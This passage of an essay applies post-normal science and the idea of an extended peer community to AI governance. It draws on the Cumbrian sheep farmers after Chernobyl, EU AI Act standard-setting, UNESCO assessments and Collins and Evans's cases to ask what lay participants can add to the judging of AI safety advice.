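- To find out whether a mineral called bentonite would bind the caesium, scientists fenced sheep into treated plots. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming the open hills would lose condition if fenced in. The scientists ignored them, and later abandoned the experiment for that reason.
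- One farmer watched 13 or 14 of his sheep fail a radiation test. When the tester repeated it, only three failed. The farmer pointed out that it is hard to hold a counter against a sheep that keeps jumping about.
- The farmers asked for measurements from the hilltops before the accident. The ministry first sent them figures from after it, and then earlier figures from the lowland coast.

The first two points required experience of hill farming, but almost anyone could have asked whether the measurements came from the right place. That question came close to exposing the scientists' main mistake, which was to apply findings from one kind of land to another.

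The case doesn't show that the farmers could have predicted how long the caesium would last. Some ecologists told Wynne that they had known and had warned the government, whose advisers were mostly interested in physics. If they were right, consulting a wider range of scientists might have corrected the forecast without the farmers' help. Deciding what to do with the sheep would still have required the farmers' knowledge.

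The farmers' judgement was less reliable about where the caesium came from. Many suspected Sellafield, the nearby nuclear plant, partly because the authorities had been secretive about a fire there in 1957. Scientists replied that one form of caesium decays much faster than another, so the ratio between them shows how old the material is. They concluded from the ratio that the caesium came from Chernobyl, but later admitted that only about half of it did. The rest came from sources including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers had been right to distrust the scientists' certainty. But the authorities' past secrecy was only a reason to ask for better evidence, and couldn't show how much of the caesium came from Sellafield.

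### Participation in governing AI

Amodio applies these ideas to the European Union's AI Act. Companies that follow the official technical standards will count as complying with the corresponding parts of the law. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, lead the writing of these standards, which turn words such as "fairness" and "robustness" into checkable requirements. They have tried to involve more outside groups, but Amodio points out that industry has far more money and technical staff, while consumer groups and trade unions often lack the time and expertise to take part on equal terms.

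Her argument is partly about who should have power, but it also raises a problem about knowledge. If the people writing a standard don't think of a harm, they won't require a test for it, and a company can comply without anyone looking for that harm. Funtowicz and Ravetz give a similar example about poisons, where an average level may be fine for general regulation but hide brief peaks or harm to especially vulnerable people. A model's average error rate could likewise hide a much higher rate for speakers of a minority language, who might be the first to notice.

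Amodio sees a better approach in two assessments developed by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. In the first, committees from government, business, universities and civil society use questionnaires and workshops to examine how well prepared their country is for AI. Its initial round covers 50 countries. In the second, people look for the ethical effects of a particular AI system, consulting those it might affect. They might find, for example, that a hiring program rejects too many applicants from one racial group.

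The link between these assessments and post-normal science is Amodio's own, reasonable interpretation, but she describes how the assessments work, not what they have found. To learn what participation adds to knowledge, researchers would need to compare the harms specialists found alone with those they found after consulting other people.

Another difficulty is that inviting people to comment doesn't improve advice if those writing it can ignore the comments, as the scientists in Cumbria ignored the farmers. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, may be an example. Many kinds of organisation helped write it, but a coalition of civil society groups complained that the third draft made important categories of risk optional and moved responsibility away from model developers. If the complaint was fair, the groups had noticed the problem but lacked the influence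 to fix it.

### Experience of systems that don't exist

The most serious objection to applying the model here is that nobody has lived or worked with superhuman AI, whereas the Cumbrian farmers had spent their lives with sheep. Local experience therefore can't contribute to the questions about catastrophe or safety methods as it did in Cumbria.

Collins and Evans describe a dispute over the weedkiller 2,4,5-T that offers a partial reply. A British scientific committee concluded that the chemical was safe if people took the right precautions. Farm workers replied that nobody could take those precautions under real working conditions. They didn't need to know more about the chemical than the committee did to challenge its conclusion, because they knew that the condition it depended on could not be met.

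Claims about AI safety often have similar conditions. Suppose a company says a powerful system will be safe because staff will review everything important it does. People who already review the output of AI systems may know that they have too little time to read it, or that managers discourage them from stopping work. Although they have no experience of superhuman AI, they have worked in the human part of the safety method. Amodio notes that the people who label data and moderate content for AI companies rarely have any authority over how the systems are governed, despite working closely with them.

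Like tests on today's models, such people's experience can show that a safety method will fail, but not that it will work on more capable systems.

### Where the peer group stops

Collins and Evans call the question of how far to widen participation "the problem of extension". They think sociologists have left the boundary between experts and everyone else unclear. They would draw it around people with relevant experience, and treat other people's rights as a political matter.

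They illustrate this by imagining that London financiers had bought the Cumbrian farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have acquired the main financial stake overnight but known nothing about sheep. A stake is therefore a poor guide to what someone can add to knowledge, although it may give them a good reason to learn.

AI makes the problem especially acute. Everyone has a stake in whether humanity survives, so a community of all stakeholders would include the whole world. If membership instead required experience of superhuman AI, nobody would qualify. The best solution is to choose members separately for each part of a question. For instance, power-station operators could examine claims about attacks on the electricity grid, and content moderators could examine claims about how well people supervise AI.

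Relevant experience may not be enough without some knowledge of the specialists' language. Collins and Evans report that AIDS activists in San Francisco gained a role in discussions of clinical trials only after learning the language of the science. Funtowicz and Ravetz also recognise that some participants ignore any evidence against their side. They ask whether such people are legitimate members of the community but give no rule for excluding them.

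In *Post-Normal Science and the complexity of transitions towards sustainability*, Ravetz (2006) later called the extended peer community an "essentially political idea" and said that the theory needed renewing. If the idea is political, the community could reasonably include everyone with a stake. But the 1993 argument was about the quality of advice, so its defenders need to say what each group of participants can add to that quality.

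### Judging advice without making forecasts

Members of the public also forecast badly, as the comparison group in the 2022 tournament did. Adding their estimates to those of an expert panel would probably make the panel's forecasts worse.

Defenders of the extended peer community can reply that judging advice is a different task from forecasting. The farmers who asked for hilltop measurements didn't need to predict how long the caesium would last. Someone who can't estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe can still ask where an estimate came from, who paid for the work, whether the people who produced it have admitted earlier mistakes, and what they would accept as evidence against it.

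This reply is convincing up to a point, but laypeople can also misjudge evidence. Collins and Evans describe two public demonstrations from 1984. In Britain, the electricity board crashed a train into a container for used nuclear fuel, and the container survived. Television viewers couldn't have known that the organisers had removed the wagon's wheels and the rails beyond the point of impact, either of which might have made the crash more damaging if left in place. In California, officials crashed an airliner carrying a new fuel meant to reduce fires, and the plane burst into flames. The fuel looked like a failure, but specialists pointed out that the crash had been more violent than planned and that some passengers could have escaped. An impressive demonstration of an AI system's safety could mislead viewers in the same way.

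People may do better when they have time and can hear from both sides. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a panel of residents whether its universities should be allowed to do research with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The panel heard from supporters and opponents, then recommended allowing the research under conditions much like the national guidelines. Participants widely regarded the process as a success. The case is encouraging for AI because the technology was new and the residents had no experience of it. But because the panel stayed close to the existing guidelines, the case is better evidence that laypeople can follow such a dispute than that they can improve on specialists' advice.

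Researchers could test this by giving panels safety reports with deliberate flaws, such as a test on the wrong kind of model or a conclusion that depends on an unrealistic precaution. They could then compare how many flaws specialists found alone and with the panels' help. This experiment would measure the skill that the reply relies on without requiring researchers to wait until 2100 for the results.
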